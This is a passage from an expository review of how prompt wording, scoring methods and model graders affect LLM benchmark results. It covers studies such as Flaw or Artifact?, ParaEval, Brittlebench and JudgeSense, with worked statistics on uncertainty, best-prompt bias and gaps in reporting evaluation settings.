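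Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from strict scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and greedy decoding, and compared two scoring methods. The strict method used option probabilities for multiple-choice questions and format rules for most of the others. In the other method, the tested model wrote an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with the reference.

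On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25 and 90 percent under strict scoring, depending on the template. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so strict scoring seems to have measured nothing under some templates. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under strict scoring and half a point with the model grader. The model grader also made rankings more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on this benchmark.

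On MATH, where the strict method already recognised equivalent expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either marking method. This supports the argument, because good rules worked as well as a model grader. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because Hua and colleagues changed both how the models answered and how their answers were marked. Some of the improvement may come from letting the models write out their answers.

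Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and some sensitivity to the template remained. Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 14 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions, even though its overall score hardly moved. GPT-4.1 mini's results varied in this way on 12 percent of SimpleQA questions, and Gemma 2's did on 48 percent of questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. Hua and colleagues call this variation minimal, which is fair for the average scores but not for individual questions. Their templates also left the question itself unchanged, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when users reword it.

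*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examines the wording of answer options. A model may know how geologists identify a mineral but give "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" a low probability because it would normally generate "Streak test". To separate knowledge from phrasing, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish models. They reasoned that models trained on the same content should know about the same amount, so a gap between their scores would come from the test.

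Their method, ParaEval, gives each option up to five paraphrases and scores it by whichever version the model finds most probable:

score of option *i* = max over versions *j* of log *P*(version *j* of option *i* | question)

The wrong options get paraphrases too. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and model size | English, standard | Spanish, standard | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval |
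|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 1B | 44.4 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| MMLU, 1B | 33.5 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 33.9 |
| MMLU, 8B | 41.2 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 41.7 |

ParaEval nearly closes the gaps. It still seems to preserve real differences between models, because the English 8B model beats the English 1B model on MMLU by 7.7 points, the same margin as under standard scoring. Bad translations of the benchmarks do not fully explain the gaps, since one also appeared between two English models. Janeiro and colleagues trained an English model on text that they had translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, it scored 4.4 points below the ordinary English model under standard scoring and 1.3 points above it (before rounding) with ParaEval.

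Janeiro and colleagues also claim, on weaker evidence, that many errors come from mismatches with the benchmark's wording rather than missing knowledge. When they paraphrased only the correct option, accuracy on the ARC questions rose by about 8 points for the 1B model and 14 points for the larger ones. But an option with six versions has six chances to get a high score. If scores were random and independent, a model that knew nothing would pick the right one of four options 67 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, because six of the nine versions scored would be correct. Real paraphrases get similar scores, so the actual advantage is smaller, but it still raises accuracy.

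When the full method gives every answer option the same help, most of the gain disappears. On ARC-Easy, the English 1B model scored slightly lower than under standard scoring. Benchmark wording therefore distorts comparisons between models trained on different text, but these results do not show that models know much more than their scores indicate.

### What remains in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, asking each model to write the letter of its answer. They altered the questions in four ways: typing errors and other changes to words, extra characters around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

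| Model | Word changes | Extra characters | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, the models' scores fell little with paraphrasing, which fits what Hua and colleagues found for average scores. Typing errors and deleted words lowered every model's score, including the strongest model's. Thinking step by step only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most damaging word changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

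Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If *p* is the share of versions of a question that the model gets right, then

total variance = variance of *p* between questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part of the variance comes from questions that a model gets right under some versions and wrong under others. It made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model's overall score can stay the same across versions even when this share is large. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and gets each of the others right under half of the versions. It scores 75 percent on average, and the second part is two thirds of the variance, but every version of the test could still give exactly 75 percent. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their figures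 also include any randomness between runs.

A single change of this kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Any swap counted, even one between two nearly equal models, so the result shows that small leads are unreliable, not that benchmarks fail to separate strong models from weak ones.

When a score drops after rewording, evaluators often suspect contamination, meaning that the model memorised the test's original wording during training. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also get some questions right only after rewording, which memorisation would not explain. Sensitivity to wording can therefore look like contamination, so evaluators should count both the answers that become wrong and those that become right before concluding that a model memorised the test.

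### Graders that react to wording

If a model grader removes much of the instability in scoring, its own stability matters. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of the same grading instructions. They tested them on 12 datasets, with tasks ranging from marking answers to rating conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

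κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Repeating an identical prompt five times at a temperature near zero gave a kappa of 0.89. People who followed the reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models averaged 0.40 in the main results table, although the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. When marking answers against a reference on a five-point scale, the models averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Temperature had as large an effect as wording, since repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0.7 gave a kappa of only 0.39.

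Rewording the grading instructions also changed which model ranked first. On reading-comprehension answers, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four models. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, so models with similar scores could easily change rank.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the effect of wording from a grader's ordinary noise. They give a grader the same instruction twice and a reworded one twice, then calculate

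cost of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

Claude Haiku gave the same verdict every time when asked the same question about whether a statement is true. When the question was reworded, it agreed with itself 95.6 percent of the time, a drop of 4.4 points. Across the graders with stable enough answers to repeated questions, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points for judging facts and 18.1 points for rating the coherence of summaries from one to five. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points, so much of the difference between the two tasks comes from the number of possible ratings.

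A noisy grader can look more stable than it is on this measure. When the researchers ran Haiku through agent software that did not let them set the temperature, rewording reduced its agreement with itself on factual judgments by 1.0 point instead of 4.4. Haiku was no more reliable, but its agreement on identical prompts had dropped from 100 to 91 percent, which left less agreement for rewording to reduce.

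Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to Hua and colleagues, who replaced strict scoring with a model grader without testing other wordings of the grader's instructions. But the factual task in *JudgeSense* gives the grader no reference answer, so the grader has to rely on what it learned in training, which is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference. Hua and colleagues got almost the same scores on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and the two graders that Calderon and colleagues used nearly always agreed. A model grader probably removes more error than it adds on closed-book questions with a simple right-or-wrong verdict, but the wording of its instructions can matter a great deal when it rates quality on a scale.

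Subasic and colleagues found that averaging the grades from five wordings of the grading instructions raised the correlation with human ratings on three datasets to about 0.54, up from between 0.42 and 0.49. They did not compare this with running one wording five times, so they cannot say how much of the gain comes from varied wording and how much from repetition. More thinking does not reliably reduce sensitivity to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that grade robots' actions, thinking made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

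### Typical, worst-case and best performance

How an evaluator should deal with this instability depends on the claim they want to make. The claim may be about how a model usually performs, how badly it can do when the wording changes, or how well it can do after elicitation, a serious effort to draw out its abilities. Averaging over prompts doesn't suit every claim.

| Claim | Test conditions | Result to report |
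|---|---|---|
| This product answers most questions correctly | Prompts like those of real users, with the product's own settings | Average score |
| This product answers correctly however people ask | Several wordings of each question, each run more than once | Share of questions right under every wording |
| This model cannot do a certain dangerous task | The best prompts, tools and settings available, perhaps with further training | Best score, confirmed on new tasks |

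**Product claims.** The average should reflect the prompts people will actually use. If a company always puts the user's text into one fixed template, only the score with that template matters, and the company can reasonably pick its best one. A high best score does not make a model easy to use. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74 percent with its best instruction but 17 percent on average. Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score for such cases:

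combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

Falcon gets 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32, while a model that scored 50 percent under every instruction would get 0.50. The formula is convenient for choosing a model for many uses, but it combines two quantities that a reader may want to see separately.

The lowest score among several prompts is a weak test of reliability, because a model can score the same under every prompt while failing on different questions each time. A stricter test is the share of questions it answers correctly under every wording. Adding wordings can lower this share but never raise it, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many were used. Faulty paraphrases also lower it. An audit of 15 paraphrases of mathematical statements in *FormInv* (2026) found that 47 percent had the wrong meaning. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), which tests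 whether small models are good enough for parts of an agent's work, recommends checking reliability across wordings before using the models that come closest to passing.

Some developers promise extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as helping to build a weapon. Average performance on ordinary prompts is the wrong measure of whether a model has reached that point, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one approach that works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that tests with its most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

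A short calculation shows why failure under one prompt is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do a task, and that any one reasonable prompt would bring out the ability 40 percent of the time if it exists. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The failure lowers the estimate only from 50 to 37.5 percent. Five failures would lower it to about 7 percent, but only if the prompts failed independently. Five rewordings of a prompt that doesn't provide a tool the task requires would add little evidence beyond the first failure. Success is much stronger evidence if the model is unlikely to succeed by luck.

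### A worked example with five prompts

Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions under five prompts and scores 62, 68, 65, 71 and 64 percent. The mean is 66 percent, the range is 62 to 71, and the best score is 71. The uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts is

standard deviation = √((16 + 4 + 1 + 25 + 4) ÷ 4) ≈ 3.5 points

standard error of the mean = 3.5 ÷ √5 ≈ 1.6 points

If the five prompts are a random sample of the prompts people would write, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average over all such prompts runs from about 62 to 70 percent. The interval is wide because five prompts allow only a rough estimate of how much prompts vary.

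This standard error covers only the choice of prompts. The choice of the 200 questions adds another standard error of up to √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200), or about 3.3 points. Adding prompts does little to reduce this second error, because a question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others. The combined standard error is up to √(1.6² + 3.3²), or about 3.7 points. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore reduce it more by adding questions than by adding a sixth prompt.

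The five scores also show only that the model's worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right under every prompt, is between 0 and 62 percent. The share it gets right under at least one prompt could be anywhere from 71 to 100 percent. An evaluator needs the results for individual questions to calculate either share.

Reporting the best prompt's score biases the result upward. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 66 percent with each of the five prompts. The measured scores would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, or about 3.9 points here, so the best score would average about 70 percent. Testing every prompt on the same questions makes the scores rise and fall together, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between prompts, the bias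 would be about 2.8 points.

The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions. Mizrahi and colleagues tested about 240 paraphrases on 100 examples of each word task. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 50 percent and the errors were independent, the highest of 240 scores would average about 64 percent. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the chosen prompt on new examples. In the worked example, the evaluator could choose the prompt on 100 questions and report its score on the other 100. This removes the bias but raises the score's standard error to about 4.7 points.

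The same problem arises when evaluators try several temperatures, thinking settings or supporting programs and publish the best result. Comparisons are also unfair if a developer tries 50 set-ups for its own model and only one for a competitor's.

### What published results disclose

A reader can correct for such choices only if the evaluator reports them. Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini had not disclosed the instruction templates behind their scores. *POSIX* (2024) found that model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model, often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

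In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and checked which settings were reported with each. Temperature was missing from 93.9 percent of the records and the maximum answer length from 95.6 percent. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that had results from both the model's developer and outsiders, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

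These figures describe what appears in public databases and leaderboards. The audit probably understates what a reader could find in the original documents, because a leaderboard may omit a temperature that the developer's system card includes. Someone comparing models on the leaderboard still cannot see that setting.

The audit is also lenient because its basic check for ordinary benchmarks requires only the temperature and the answer limit, so a result can pass without the prompt, the thinking effort or the number of runs. Thinking effort alone can change how a reader should interpret a score. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking and describe its results as a lower bound, which a reader could not infer from the name "GPT-5". Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 rejects a temperature setting, so Bellibatlu and colleagues ran it at the provider's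 default and recorded this for every answer.

Repeating evaluations independently could show the effect of unreported settings, but this is rarely done. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In the 181 cases where several organisations had published the same measure for the same model, the results differed by more than the audit's 5 percent threshold 51.9 percent of the time. The audit cannot show how many of these differences come from prompts, decoding settings or sampling noise, because the records rarely include the necessary details.

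A usable report on the model in the worked example would take only a few lines. It would give the average score of 66 percent over five prompts, the range of 62 to 71 percent, the number of questions (200), the number of runs per prompt (one), the temperature and thinking effort, and the rule or model that marked the answers. If the report also included the prompts and individual results, readers could work out the worst case themselves.
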